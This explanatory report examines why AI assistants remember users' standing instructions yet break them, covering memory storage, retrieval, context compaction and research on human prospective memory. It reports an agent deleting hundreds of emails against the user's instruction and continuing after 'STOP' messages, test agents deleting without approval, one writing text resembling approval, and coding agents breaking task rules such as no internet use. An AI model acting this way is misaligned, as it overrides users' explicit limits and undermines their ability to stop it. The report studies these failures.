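# Why AI assistants remember a user's standing instructions and still do not follow them

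## How a standing instruction is stored and reaches a later answer

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini run on language models, programs that write an answer from the text they are given. Their makers have added memory so that the assistants can carry what a user tells them into later conversations. A standing instruction is something a user tells an assistant once and wants it to follow until the user changes or withdraws it. Assistants can often repeat such an instruction when asked, but still break it in a later task.

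Suppose a user tells an assistant in March, "Never book me a flight that leaves before 9 a.m." In June, the user asks for the cheapest way to reach a Tuesday meeting in Denver. The assistant books the cheapest flight, which leaves at 7:15 a.m.

There are five main explanations, and more than one can be true. The instruction may have been lost between March and June. The assistant may still have it but not recognise that it applies to a question about Denver. The assistant may give the low fare more weight. The system may treat the instruction as only weak evidence of what the user likes. And sometimes the assistant is partly right to set the instruction aside, for instance if no later flight arrives in time for the meeting.

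### Instructions, facts, tastes and one-off requests

Moghe, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting User Requests in the Context of Natural Language Standing Instructions*, defined standing instructions as statements by the user that "change or prescribe system behaviour under certain circumstances". *Ask Now, Use Later* (2026), a benchmark for long-lived assistants, similarly defines them as rules for how to handle a recurring decision, rather than just details of the current task. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) provides a test, designed for use within a single conversation, in which an instruction counts as standing if it would still apply when the user asked an unrelated question several turns later. The flight rule passes because it would still apply after a question about soup recipes.

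Other things that users say about early flights do not pass, or do not prescribe anything:

| What the user says in March | Kind | What it asks of the assistant in June |
|---|---|---|
| "Never book me a flight that leaves before 9 a.m." | Standing instruction | Leave out the 7:15 flight, or ask first |
| "I live 90 minutes from the airport." | Fact about the user | Nothing definite, though it makes an early flight less attractive |
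| "I'm not a morning person." | Taste | Count the early hour against the flight, and perhaps still choose it for the price |
| "Find me something after 9 this time." | One-off request | Nothing, because it ended with the March trip |

Products often store standing instructions and facts about the user in the same place. The examples in Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* include both "Always give me vegetarian recipes" and a reminder that the user does not own a car.

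Researchers also mix instructions with facts and tastes, which affects how far their percentages apply to instructions. According to *Locomo-Plus* (2026), earlier benchmarks of conversational memory mostly test whether a model can recall clearly stated facts. In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 100 cases in which memory ought to help, and classed 74 of them as retrieval of one or more facts. Even the dataset of Moghe and colleagues contains many tastes phrased as rules, such as American Airlines being the user's "go-to" for flights. A high score for recalling facts is therefore weak evidence that an assistant will obey an instruction. Testing tastes can also make an assistant look more disobedient than it is, because a good price, for example, may fairly override a taste.

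### From March to June in five steps

Each conversation is a session, and a session starts without the text of earlier ones. When the model writes an answer, it can use only the text in its context window, which has limited space. The March instruction therefore has to reach the June session through the assistant memory, a store of notes or past conversations from which the system adds text to later sessions.

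A standing instruction begins as a sentence from the user, which may be less clear than it sounds. The system will later have to guess whatever the user leaves open. For example, "Never book me a flight that leaves before 9 a.m." does not specify whether the assistant may suggest a 7:15 flight and let the user decide, or whether the rule covers the second leg of a connecting journey.

Next, a language model usually decides whether the sentence deserves a note and, if it does, writes one. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a June 2026 account of ChatGPT's memory, explains that the first version wrote notes only during the conversation and relied on strong cues, such as an explicit request to remember something. It could therefore fail to save a rule that a user mentioned in passing.

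The stored note can also be weaker than what the user said. The booking agent in *MAESTRO* (2026) is prompted to mark a preference as "hard" if the user will accept only matching options, and as "soft" otherwise or when the case is ambiguous. It treats words such as "must" and "only" as signs of a hard preference, and "like" and "want" as signs of a soft one. If a user says "I don't want flights before 9", the agent could therefore store a soft preference, which a low fare can outweigh.

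Privacy rules stop Claude from saving topics such as health or religion by default, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*. An instruction that rests on a medical condition may therefore go unsaved until the user turns on a setting. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a gluten allergy, which Claude will remember for recipes once the setting is on.

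The third step is storage, and a note may change over three months. OpenAI now runs a background process called dreaming that rewrites ChatGPT's memory from many conversations. It is meant to keep notes current, so "going to Singapore in July" becomes "went to Singapore" after the trip. The flight rule has no end date, so the process has to leave it unchanged while revising other notes. In the thread *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories* on OpenAI's user forum, one user who had treated the older itemised list as a "lightweight configuration layer" called the change "really disruptive". That is a single complaint, but the user was using memory for standing instructions.

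A note can also be saved in a different store from the one the assistant uses for a later answer. According to Google's *Customize Gemini in Workspace's responses with your instructions*, instructions for Gemini inside Gmail, Docs and the other office programs do not sync with those in the separate Gemini app. If a user states the flight rule in Gmail and then asks about Denver in the app, the app does not have the rule.

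In June the system has to place the note in the new session's context window, but sometimes a setting prevents this. Claude users can turn memory off for one chat, and ChatGPT users can start a temporary chat without personalisation. Gemini users can switch off Personal Intelligence for a single chat, which also removes their instructions from it. If no setting interferes, whether the note is included depends on how the system picks notes.

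Finally, the model writes its answer. Even if the note, the request and a list of fares are all in the context window, the model can still pick the 7:15. The note is text like the rest of the prompt, so it makes some answers more likely but doesn't rule any out. In a long session, the system may also compact the conversation before this point, replacing it with a summary that may omit the instruction.

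### Adding every note, or searching for a few

The simplest way to place notes is to add all of them to every prompt:

prompt = notes + request

Pulipaka and colleagues write this as *p* = [*M* ‖ *q*], where *M* is the full set of notes about the user, *q* is the new request, and the bars mean that the system joins the two texts. They report that deployed assistants usually work this way, judging from system prompts (the hidden text at the start of a conversation) that people had extracted from the products. With this method the flight note is present whatever the user asks. However, every note takes up part of the context window each time, including the many that are irrelevant to the request. This is manageable with ten notes but impractical with several years of conversations.

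The alternative is retrieval, in which the system searches the store and adds only the notes it finds to the context window. Generating an answer with the help of documents retrieved for the request is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Most systems search by embedding. A separate model turns each note and each request into a long list of numbers, its embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system then retrieves the few notes whose lists are closest to the request's.

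This works well when the request resembles the note. For example, the flight rule would be easy to retrieve with "What time do I like to fly?" The June request mentions Denver, a Tuesday, a meeting and a low price, none of which appear in the note about 9 a.m., and it doesn't contain the word "flight". An embedding model may still place both texts near the subject of travel, but notes about the user's sister in Denver, the team call on Tuesdays and a liking for cheap hotels may be closer to the request, and only the closest few notes are retrieved. The 7:15 departure time connects the request to the rule, but the assistant sees it only after looking at fares, so a system that searches its memory just once, at the start, searches too early.

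*T-Mem* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives another example of the same problem. A user mentions that a colleague has a serious seafood allergy, and a month later asks where to take the team for dinner. The paper compares five existing memory systems on two tests built on conversations that run over many sessions. In LoCoMo, the question and answer tend to share words or names, while in LoCoMo-Plus only the situation links them. All five systems scored lower on LoCoMo-Plus, by between 28 and 50 percentage points. Mem0 fell from 64.9% to 15.8%, and HyperMem, the best of the five, fell from 77.0% to 48.6%.

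Search problems cannot fully explain this. In the same comparison, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both since replaced, received the complete conversation history in the prompt and did not need to search. GPT-4o still dropped from 66.1% to 21.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 71.5% to 26.1%. Evidently, having the right sentence somewhere in a long prompt was not enough for these models to use it reliably.

### What the makers document and what they promise

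ChatGPT has two places for the flight rule. One is custom instructions, a text box that holds up to 1,500 characters for free users and 5,000 on most paid plans. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* states that the contents apply to all chats and describes them as anything the user would like ChatGPT "to consider". The other is memory, which is more selective. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT decides which of the available information is relevant to a response, does not search the user's history every time, and does not keep every detail. Users can read a summary of what it remembers, but the summary may leave things out, so a user who does not find the flight rule there cannot be sure that it is gone. OpenAI's *Dreaming* gives one of the goals the company uses to evaluate memory, though not a guarantee: after a user describes a preference, ChatGPT "should take actions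 that are consistent with that preference going forward".

Anthropic makes a similar distinction for Claude. Claude's memory is a set of short notes, organized by topic, that it saves during the chat and the user can open and edit. Searching past chats is a separate function that uses RAG. Rules that should always hold go in a settings field named "Instructions for Claude". Anthropic's *Understanding Claude's personalization features* says that the field's contents apply to all of a user's conversations and that Claude "should consider" them.

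Anthropic is more direct with users of Claude Code, its coding tool. Claude Code loads a file of the user's instructions at the start of every session, and Anthropic tells users that Claude tries to follow the file but that "there's no guarantee of strict compliance". Claude Code also combines the two ways of placing notes. It loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index of Claude's own notes, whichever comes first, and Claude opens the detailed files only when it judges them necessary.

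Google's *Custom instructions for Gemini in Workspace now available in more apps* (September 2026) uses the strongest verb, describing instructions "that Gemini respects" across its office programs. Gemini saves an instruction automatically when the user writes a phrase such as "from now on". It can hold up to 1,000 instructions, and users can check under a response whether it drew on any. But the announcement is about style, tone and formatting, and using bullet points on request is a much smaller commitment than refusing to book a cheap flight that breaks an instruction.

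### Multiplying the chances

The steps combine into a simple formula:

P(followed) = P(stored) × P(in the prompt, given stored) × P(followed, given in the prompt)

The first factor covers everything up to and including storage, the second covers placing the note in the prompt, and the third covers writing the answer. With invented values of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60, the result is 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.46, so the assistant breaks the rule more than half the time even though no single value is below 0.60. Perfect storage would raise the result only to 0.48 and perfect placing to 0.57, while a model that always obeyed what was in its prompt would raise it to 0.76.

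The formula also shows how an assistant can seem to remember an instruction well. If the user asks in June, "what did I tell you about early flights?", the question closely resembles the note, so the second factor rises to nearly 1 and the assistant answers correctly about 95% of the time. The second factor is lower for the Denver request because its wording is less like the note's.

It leaves out compliance by luck. If the note never reaches the prompt but the cheapest flight happens to leave at 11, the booking still follows the rule. The note is missing for 24% of bookings. If half of those follow the rule by luck, the share of bookings that follow it rises by 12 percentage points, to 58%.

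Moghe and colleagues had already made a similar division in 2023, between selecting the instructions that apply and turning them into an action. With language models of that time, their best method produced exactly the right action in 46% of cases. The match with the invented example is a coincidence. Their test supplied the instructions directly instead of carrying them over from an earlier session, and it counted an action as a failure if it had the wrong destination or broke an instruction.

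OpenAI has published figures for a current product that come closer to measuring the whole chain. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* reports that between the 2025 and 2026 versions of ChatGPT's memory, factual recall rose from 67.9% to 82.8% and adherence to preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%. These tests span sessions, and OpenAI identifies the systems by memory version, not by model. Its example of a preference test is a vegetarian who asks for meal ideas, a request much more closely related to the note than 9 a.m. is to Denver. The 71.3% score does not show whether, in the remaining 28.7% of cases, the note was never saved, was saved but did not reach the prompt, or was in the prompt but had no effect.

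## First view: the instruction is lost before the model writes its answer

One explanation for the 7:15 booking is that the flight rule never reached the model in June. If the March sentence had been in its prompt, the model would have left the early flight out. In the three-factor formula, this view means that P(followed, given in the prompt) is close to 1 and that the failures occur in storing the rule or placing it in the prompt.

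The best support for this view is that models almost always follow an instruction placed right before the request. *Lost in Context Compaction* tested models on 15 standing instructions written for the study, such as a request for metric units. It paired each instruction with a later question that had two possible answers, only one of which followed the instruction. When the instruction came immediately before the question, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b picked the answer that followed it 93.5% to 99.7% of the time. Two smaller models, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B and Google's Gemma-4-E4B, did so more than 99% of the time in the one setting where they were tested. Without the instruction, the three models picked that answer 38% to 51% of the time, roughly what guessing would give.

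All three models are far behind the best ones of late 2026. If even they follow an instruction placed next to the request, then an assistant that breaks a user's instruction may not have had it in its prompt. A search may have failed to find the instruction, or a summary may have left it out.

### When the search misses the note

Yuan, Su and Yao (2026), in *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, measured how much depends on the search. They put 1,540 questions from the LoCoMo benchmark, about ten multi-session conversations, to a single model, GPT-5-mini, which newer models have since replaced. Only the memory changed. They wrote it in three ways:

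- raw conversation, cut into pieces of three turns
- separate facts that a language model extracted and checked against older facts, as the memory product Mem0 does
- one summary paragraph for each session, modelled on an earlier system called MemGPT

They also searched each store by embedding, by keyword (scoring a note by the words it shares with the question), and by a combination in which GPT-5.2 chose the best notes from both lists. Every search placed five notes in the prompt. The table gives the share of correct answers and, in brackets, the share of questions that failed at retrieval.

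| What the system stored | Embedding search | Keyword search | Combined search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw conversation | 77.9% (15.8%) | 59.2% (35.3%) | 81.1% (11.4%) |
| Extracted facts | 72.2% (21.2%) | 49.4% (46.3%) | 77.3% (15.1%) |
| Session summaries | 70.1% (20.4%) | 62.7% (29.8%) | 73.3% (18.2%) |
| Average accuracy | 73.4% | 57.1% | 77.2% |

The choice of search method changed average accuracy by 20 points. The choice of what to store mattered less. Averaged over the three search methods, the best and worst storage methods differed by about 6 points. Yuan and colleagues put the effect of storage at 3 to 8 points, but their figures for keyword search show a gap of 13. Storing the raw conversation, which takes the least processing, gave the highest accuracy with two of the three search methods.

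A language model sorted GPT-5-mini's wrong answers by cause. A wrong answer counted as a retrieval failure if the five notes did not contain enough to answer the question, and as a utilisation failure if at least one relevant note was in the prompt. Answers that contradicted the notes counted as hallucinations. Retrieval failures made up 11% to 46% of all questions, utilisation failures 4% to 8%, and hallucinations about 1%.

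The utilisation failures barely changed as the search got worse. In all nine combinations, GPT-5-mini correctly answered between 88% and 93% of the questions that did not fail at retrieval. As the first view predicts, the model does about equally well with the information it receives, and the differences in results come from that information.

The retrieval category also includes details that the system never stored. When the system stores the raw conversation, nothing is missing, so the 15.8% under embedding search must come almost entirely from the search. The figure is about 5 points higher when the system stores extracted facts or session summaries instead. That increase is a rough estimate of how much was lost in writing the notes, though rewording a note also changes whether a search finds it. The distinction matters for fixing an assistant, because a better search cannot recover a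 flight rule that the system never stored.

LoCoMo is also an easy test of search. One of its questions is "When did Melanie run a charity race?", and the sentence that answers it contains both "charity race" and the speaker's name. Embedding search over the raw text still failed on about one question in six. The request for a cheap way to reach Denver has much less in common with the flight rule, so the search would probably miss that rule more often.

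*Locomo-Plus* builds its test around this difficulty. Language models first wrote short exchanges in which a speaker reveals something worth remembering, then wrote remarks that the same speaker might make between a week and several months later. Their instructions were to write remarks that are "something humans can recall from, but similarity-based retrievers cannot", and not to reuse nouns or verbs. *Locomo-Plus* excludes any pair that a keyword or embedding comparison rated as similar, and people checked that a good reply to each remaining remark needed the earlier exchange.

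In one pair, a manager says she turns down clients with unrealistic timelines because her team's wellbeing matters more to her than profit. Much later, she mentions watching her child fall asleep over homework and realises how exhausted her own family is. The paper's introduction has an example closer to a standing instruction, in which a user preparing for an exam wants to minimise distractions and later asks whether to start a new television series. In both cases, the cue (the event or request that should prompt the model to use the earlier statement) shares few words with that statement.

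GPT-4o, given the five most relevant passages from an embedding search, correctly answered 37% to 45% of the ordinary LoCoMo questions and 12% to 16% of those in LoCoMo-Plus. Three dedicated memory systems built on the same model scored 15% to 17%. TriggerBench, a test of whether models remember to act, also found that search misses cues that look unrelated to the stored note.

However, GPT-4o did not do much better with the whole conversation in its prompt, scoring 21%. The search therefore lowered its score by 5 to 9 points, but it failed 79% of the time even without that loss. The ten other models that received the full text also failed most of the time, scoring between 10% and 26%.

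Two things qualify this result. First, the scoring is strict. A judge model marks a reply wrong if it is generic and doesn't address the earlier remark, so a kind but general answer to the tired manager fails. Many people who would certainly call the 7:15 booking a mistake would not call this answer one. Second, the result depends partly on the length of the conversation. In longer conversations, scores on these remarks fell sharply, while recall of simple facts held up.

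### When a summary leaves the instruction out

A search can only miss notes that exist, whereas compaction can remove the instruction itself.

The best-known case comes from Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta. In February 2026 she connected OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can manage a user's email and calendar, to her inbox. According to her post, reproduced in Willison (2026), she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting. She wrote "Do not do that" and then "STOP OPENCLAW" from her phone, but it continued until she reached the computer running it and shut it down. By then it had deleted hundreds of emails, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

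Yue said that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that during compaction the agent "lost my original instruction". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records this as her own account. OpenClaw keeps some of its instructions in files, and before the incident she had deleted every instruction to be proactive that she could find there. She told a commenter that she might have missed one, and called this "the part I haven't figured out yet". Compaction does not obviously explain why her later messages had no effect, since she had only just sent them. Perhaps the agent did not read new messages while it was running commands.

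Afterwards the agent wrote the rule into its memory. The rule would have been safer there from the start, because a note in memory does not depend on the summary of one conversation.

*Lost in Context Compaction* recreated the situation with gpt-oss-120b in a single session. The agent received an inbox of 460 emails, most of them from the public archive of the energy company Enron, and an instruction to suggest deletions but not to act until told. It had a working delete function that did not ask for confirmation. Once the conversation passed 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read), the system compacted it with the same summarising prompt that OpenClaw uses. A scripted user then wrote something like "continue", without ever approving a deletion.

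The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted emails in 30 of them after compaction. When the scripted user repeated the rule in the first message after compaction, the agent deleted emails in 13.

The summary had kept the rule in only 25 of the 100 sessions, even though OpenClaw's prompt contains a heading for constraints and preferences. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had dropped the rule (37%), and in 2 of the 25 where the summary had kept it (8%).

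That difference is large, but it rests on fewer cases than it seems to. The researchers made 20 summaries and continued each one five times, using a different phrase each time, so the 25 sessions with the rule came from only five summaries. The zero before compaction likewise comes from 20 separate runs. In 47 of the 75 sessions without the rule, the agent still deleted nothing.

### How much survives a summary

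To see how common such losses are, the same researchers inserted each of their 15 instructions into long histories of chats, work with software tools, and web research. They compacted the histories in several ways, and a judge model checked whether each summary still contained the instruction. On average, the summaries kept 17% of the instructions.

This average covers very different methods. Keeping only the last five turns preserved almost nothing. GPT-5.4-mini, using OpenClaw's prompt, kept 98% of the instructions in research sessions and 88% in tool sessions, but only 7% in chats. No method kept more than 28% in chats, which were unusually hard because the researchers had joined over a hundred shorter conversations to make each one. The 17% average is therefore a reason to worry about compaction in general, but a poor estimate of how often any particular assistant loses an instruction.

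The wording of an instruction had some effect on whether the model kept it, but its position mattered more. In tool sessions with OpenClaw's prompt, calling the instruction "an important constraint" raised the share that gpt-oss-120b kept from 24% to 38%. The same model kept 36% of instructions from the first message, 57% from the middle of the conversation and 80% from the last message before compaction. A rule given at the start of a long session, where most people would put it, is therefore the most likely to be lost.

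A surviving sentence is only useful if it changes what the model does, so the researchers also measured behaviour. Their questions have two answers, and a model with no instruction at all picks the right one about half the time. They corrected for this with a measure called effective retention:

ER = (*c*<sub>compacted</sub> − *c*<sub>none</sub>) / (*c*<sub>beside</sub> − *c*<sub>none</sub>)

Each *c* is the share of answers that follow the instruction. For *c*<sub>compacted</sub>, the user gave the instruction before compaction. For *c*<sub>none</sub>, the model has the full history without the instruction. For *c*<sub>beside</sub>, the instruction comes after the summary, immediately before the question. A value of 1 means that compaction did not reduce how often the model follows the instruction, and 0 means that the model follows it no more often than if the user had never given it.

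For instance, when gpt-oss-120b summarised tool sessions using a prompt published by Anthropic, 58.5% of later answers complied with the instruction. Even without the instruction, 46.1% of answers complied, and 98.3% did when it was placed beside the question. Effective retention is therefore (58.5 − 46.1) / (98.3 − 46.1) = 0.24, so about three quarters of the instruction's effect was lost even though more than half of the answers complied.

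To fix this, the researchers stopped relying on the summariser to preserve instructions. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, reads each user message as it arrives and copies any standing instruction to a separate list. After compaction, the system adds the list to the end of the summary. The list held between 90% and 95% of the instructions, depending on the kind of session. The share of answers that followed them rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%, close to the best possible result.

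Telling the summariser to preserve the user's instructions helped much less. In the chats, this raised retention from 1% to 25% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3% to 38% for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

The extractor is strong evidence for the first view, because the model that answers stayed the same and only its prompt changed. But the change both restored the missing instruction and moved it from long before the question to right beside it.

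### Which instructions a summary drops

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studied larger models on long programming and research tasks, again within single sessions. In one benchmark, ProgramBench, an agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. The task sets three rules: do not copy the original, do not use the internet, and write an original implementation. The researchers checked which of these rules each summary still contained.

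On average, the first summary in a run was missing 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth was missing 1.93, and the thirtieth was missing 2.65. Each summary draws on the one before, so a rule that is dropped once cannot be recovered. The rules were lost even though the summarising prompt included an explicit request for "constraints, or preferences that should persist".

Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 dropped 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73. The two OpenAI models also compacted far more often at the lowest threshold, so they probably produced most of the late summaries. Some of the increase over a run may therefore reflect which models were still producing summaries.

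Salle and colleagues also examined 44 recorded sessions of real people working with a coding agent, and found 269 instructions that still applied when compaction happened. The summaries kept 81% of them, compared with 17% in the earlier study. The difference is not surprising, because more than a third of these instructions described a feature the user wanted, which the agent was unlikely to forget while building it, whereas the earlier researchers inserted theirs into conversations about something else.

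The losses were uneven:

| Kind of instruction | Example | Share dropped |
|---|---|---|
| What to build | Show a warning under a certain condition | 6.2% |
| How to work | Pause for review between phases | 35.9% |
| What to leave alone | Do not touch a certain file | 36.8% |

Summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone roughly six times as often as they dropped descriptions of what to build. With a second judge model from another company, the measured overall loss was 24.5% instead of 19%, but the pattern was the same.

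Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary includes what it needs to continue the task, and that it can continue without the rules but needs them to continue correctly. If so, instructions like the flight rule are most at risk. A summary of a long June session would probably mention Denver, Tuesday and the low fare, because the model needs them to book the flight, but it could leave out the 9 a.m. limit because the booking can go ahead without it.

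These experiments all cover a single session, but the flight rule has to last from March to June. ChatGPT's background process also condenses many conversations into a shorter text, so it could lose rules in the same way, but none of these studies tested it. The closest evidence across sessions comes from Yuan and colleagues. With embedding search, they got 8 points fewer correct answers from session summaries than from raw conversation. Their experiment tested facts, and summaries may preserve rules less well.

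### Why benchmarks hide the loss

Although summaries drop so much, agents mostly did not do visibly worse after compaction. Salle and colleagues set compaction to begin at different points between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same throughout. GPT-5.4 compacted an average of 15 times per run at the lowest setting and only twice at the highest. GPT-5.3-Codex's score did fall on one of the three benchmarks, from about 0.60 to 0.38 at the lowest setting.

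The reason is that these benchmarks have a fixed goal and no user who adds instructions along the way. The agent saves its work in files, which it can reread after compaction to see what it has built and what remains. But a rule such as "no internet access" exists only in the conversation, so the agent can't recover it from a file.

The scores also don't measure whether the agent followed the rules. A program that passes its tests gets full marks even if the agent downloaded the answer. Salle and colleagues therefore recalculated the scores on two benchmarks, giving zero to every run that broke a rule. The original scores stayed within 0.07 of the average for each task, however often the agent compacted. The recalculated scores fell from 0.03 below the average in runs without compaction to 0.28 below it in runs with 32 or more compactions. Compaction may not be the cause, because longer runs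 also give an agent more time to cheat.

A travel benchmark could miss the same problem. If it checked only whether the assistant found the cheapest flight that arrives in time for the meeting, it would mark the 7:15 as correct.

A trial run can also mislead simply because it is too short. In *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, Ahmed (2026) describes how Yue first tried OpenClaw on a small "toy" inbox and later called moving to her real one a "rookie mistake". The small inbox never filled the context window, so the trial could not show what compaction would do to her instruction.

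### When the instruction arrives and the model still breaks it

The first view is right only if instructions get lost before the model writes its answer and models follow the instructions that are not lost. The evidence for the second claim is weaker.

Yuan and colleagues found a low rate of utilisation failures, 4% to 8%, using questions that identify the fact needed to answer them. From the question "When did Melanie run a charity race?", the model can tell which note matters and that it should repeat it. This is a recall test, which asks the assistant directly for what it was told. The Denver request is an action test, which gives the assistant a task where the instruction should matter but doesn't mention the instruction. A model could answer nearly every question in the study correctly and still overlook a note about 9 a.m. while comparing fares. Only paired tests, which check recall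 and action for the same instruction, can measure how often that happens.

The inbox experiment did involve action, and in 13 sessions the agent deleted emails although the user had just repeated the rule. In one of them, the agent wrote something that resembled the user's approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation while calling the delete function, then deleted eight emails. The summary may have contributed to these failures, even though the rule was in the prompt. In one session the researchers describe, the summary had changed the task from suggesting deletions to carrying them out, so repeating the rule would have left the agent with a goal that contradicted it.

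The clearest test leaves out compaction. *Lost in Context Compaction* also gave models the full history of about 100,000 tokens, with the instruction in the first message, so nothing was missing and the models had nothing to search for. The table shows how often three models followed the instruction in tool sessions.

| Model | No instruction | Instruction at the start of the full history | Instruction given before compaction | Instruction beside the question |
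|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 46.1% | 65.1% | 58.5% | 98.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 44.5% | 45.7% | 59.8% | 99.9% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 37.9% | 39.3% | 45.8% | 99.4% |

With the full history, the instruction had only part of its normal effect on gpt-oss-120b and almost none on the other two models. Those two did better after compaction, even though the summaries had kept fewer than one instruction in five. This was presumably because a surviving instruction then had much less text around it. The pattern does not depend on the two-answer format. When gpt-oss-120b could write freely and call tools, it followed six of the instructions 73% of the time with the full history and almost 100% of the time when the instruction was beside the request.

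A defender of the first view could reasonably count an instruction buried under 100,000 tokens as lost, but this changes the claim. The instruction is already in the prompt, so the fault lies in how the model uses a long text, and better storage and search would not help. The broader claim is also less useful for explaining the flight rule. If the June session is new and short, and the system places the note just before the request, distance cannot explain the 7:15 booking. Distance would be a plausible cause only after a long discussion of hotels and meeting times.

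A model that loses an instruction also does not always break it. The same researchers collected 126 instructions that people had written in real software projects. No summary method kept more than 29% of them, yet gpt-oss-120b still gave the right answer 80% to 86% of the time after compaction, compared with 93% to 98% when the instruction was next to the question. Many of these instructions may have asked for what a sensible agent would do anyway, and sometimes the agent had repeated the instruction in its own later messages. But without the flight rule, a sensible agent looking for the cheapest flight would choose the 7:15, which the rule forbids.

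Salle and colleagues checked whether agents broke the instructions that summaries had dropped. In the recorded sessions, agents broke 7 of the 24 dropped instructions that became relevant again (29%) and 26 of the 137 that the summary had kept (19%). On ProgramBench, agents broke a dropped rule before the next compaction in 0.6% of cases and a kept rule in 0.3%. Both differences fit the first view, but the numbers are small enough for chance to explain them.

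The timing of violations on ProgramBench is harder to reconcile with this view, at least for one model. Claude Opus 4.6 broke a rule in 12 runs. In 10 of them it did so before the first compaction, typically within about the first 30 steps of a run of some 1,400. The user's original wording of the rules was still in its context window at that point. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex mostly broke rules after a summary had dropped them, but their summaries dropped rules so regularly that almost any later violation would have followed such an omission.

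## Second view: remembering to act is a separate ability, as studies of people show

Claude Opus 4.6 broke ProgramBench rules that were still in its context window, so lost instructions cannot explain that failure. Another explanation for the 7:15 booking is that the assistant has the flight rule and would repeat it if asked, but the request for a trip to Denver does not prompt it to apply the rule.

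People fail in this way too. Someone who means to post a letter on the way to work can walk past the postbox with the letter in their bag. If a colleague asks an hour later what they had meant to do, they can answer at once. Psychologists call this a failure of prospective memory, the ability to remember to do something at the right later moment without being asked. They distinguish it from retrospective memory, which is memory for things already learned or experienced. According to *Why do we forget?*, a 2026 study of everyday lapses, about half of all daily mental slips concern things people intended to do.

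Slips in daily life are hard to interpret because someone who did not make a phone call may have forgotten to or decided not to. In a laboratory, experimenters can set both the intention and the moment for acting on it.

### Remembering what to do and remembering to do it

Einstein and McDaniel (1990), in *Normal Aging and Prospective Memory*, designed the task that many later researchers have adapted. The participants' ongoing task was to read lists of words and recall them. Before they started, the experimenters told them to press a key whenever a particular word, the cue, appeared in a list. The participants had to notice, while trying to memorise the list, that one of its words was a signal to press the key.

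Einstein and McDaniel wanted to know whether remembering to act becomes harder with age. Their older participants did worse than the young ones on tests of retrospective memory, but in both experiments they remembered to press the key about as often as the young ones. A person's ability to recall words also did not reliably predict how often they would remember to act. Maylor et al. (2002) quote another psychologist's reaction: "here was one form of memory that seemed to obey different laws".

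Two experiments cannot fully support this conclusion. Cues have to be rare in this kind of task, and later versions often include only four, so each person's score is rough and a real relation between the two abilities can be missed. The abilities also cannot be fully independent, since people cannot carry out an intention if they have forgotten what it was.

Some researchers therefore score the two parts separately. *Transparent Meta-Analysis of Prospective Memory and Aging* describes a lenient score, which only requires a person to realise that something is due when the cue appears, and a strict score, which also requires them to do the right thing. A travel assistant would earn the lenient score if it paused at the 7:15 flight because the user had some rule about flight times. It would earn the strict score only if it also applied the correct hour from that rule.

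A recall test cannot measure whether the assistant would stop at all, because the question itself tells it that the rule matters now.

In the 1990 experiments, people also performed better when they had external aids or when the cue words were unfamiliar, presumably because unfamiliar words stand out more. A reminder next to the request is an external aid, and it had a large effect on the models in *Lost in Context Compaction*.

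### Do people have to keep watching for the cue?

Psychologists have two main theories of how a busy person notices a cue. Smith (2003) proposed that people have to keep some of their attention on preparing for the cue, or they will not remember to act. Attention is limited, so her theory predicts that merely holding an intention slows people down at whatever else they are doing.

To test this, Smith used a lexical decision task, in which people see strings of letters and decide as fast as they can whether each is a word. Half the participants also had an intention to carry out when a cue appeared. Valdez and Bugg (2026) recount in *Is Prospective Memory Monitoring Governed by Dual Processes* that this half decided more slowly. Psychologists call this slowdown the cost of the intention, and usually take it as a sign that people are monitoring for the cue.

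*Strategic and Automatic Processes in Prospective Memory Retrieval* (McDaniel and Einstein, 2000) presents the multiprocess theory, in which people can monitor for a cue but don't have to, because the cue can also bring the intention to mind more or less automatically. For example, you might see a friend and suddenly remember that you have a message for them, even though you hadn't been looking out for anyone.

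Both theories can explain a slowdown, because a person may monitor for a cue that would have reminded them anyway. Einstein and McDaniel made roughly this argument in *Prospective Memory and What Costs Do Not Reveal About Retrieval Processes*. They were disputing Smith and three colleagues, who in 2007 had found a slowdown even with a single conspicuous cue and concluded that intentions never come to mind unaided. Researchers also disagree about what causes the slowdown. *Dual pathways to prospective remembering* acknowledges a rival interpretation by Heathcote and colleagues (2015), who think that people deliberately answer more slowly so that the cue has time to register.

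The more informative cases are therefore those where people show no cost. If they still remember to act, monitoring can hardly be necessary.

### Cues that the task makes people notice

Whether people manage this depends largely on how the cue relates to the ongoing task. People have to process a focal cue to do the task, but they can ignore a non-focal cue and still do the task properly. In lexical decision, the whole word "tortoise" is a focal cue because people have to read each word to judge it. The syllable "tor" is a non-focal cue because they can recognise "tortoise" as a word without thinking about its syllables.

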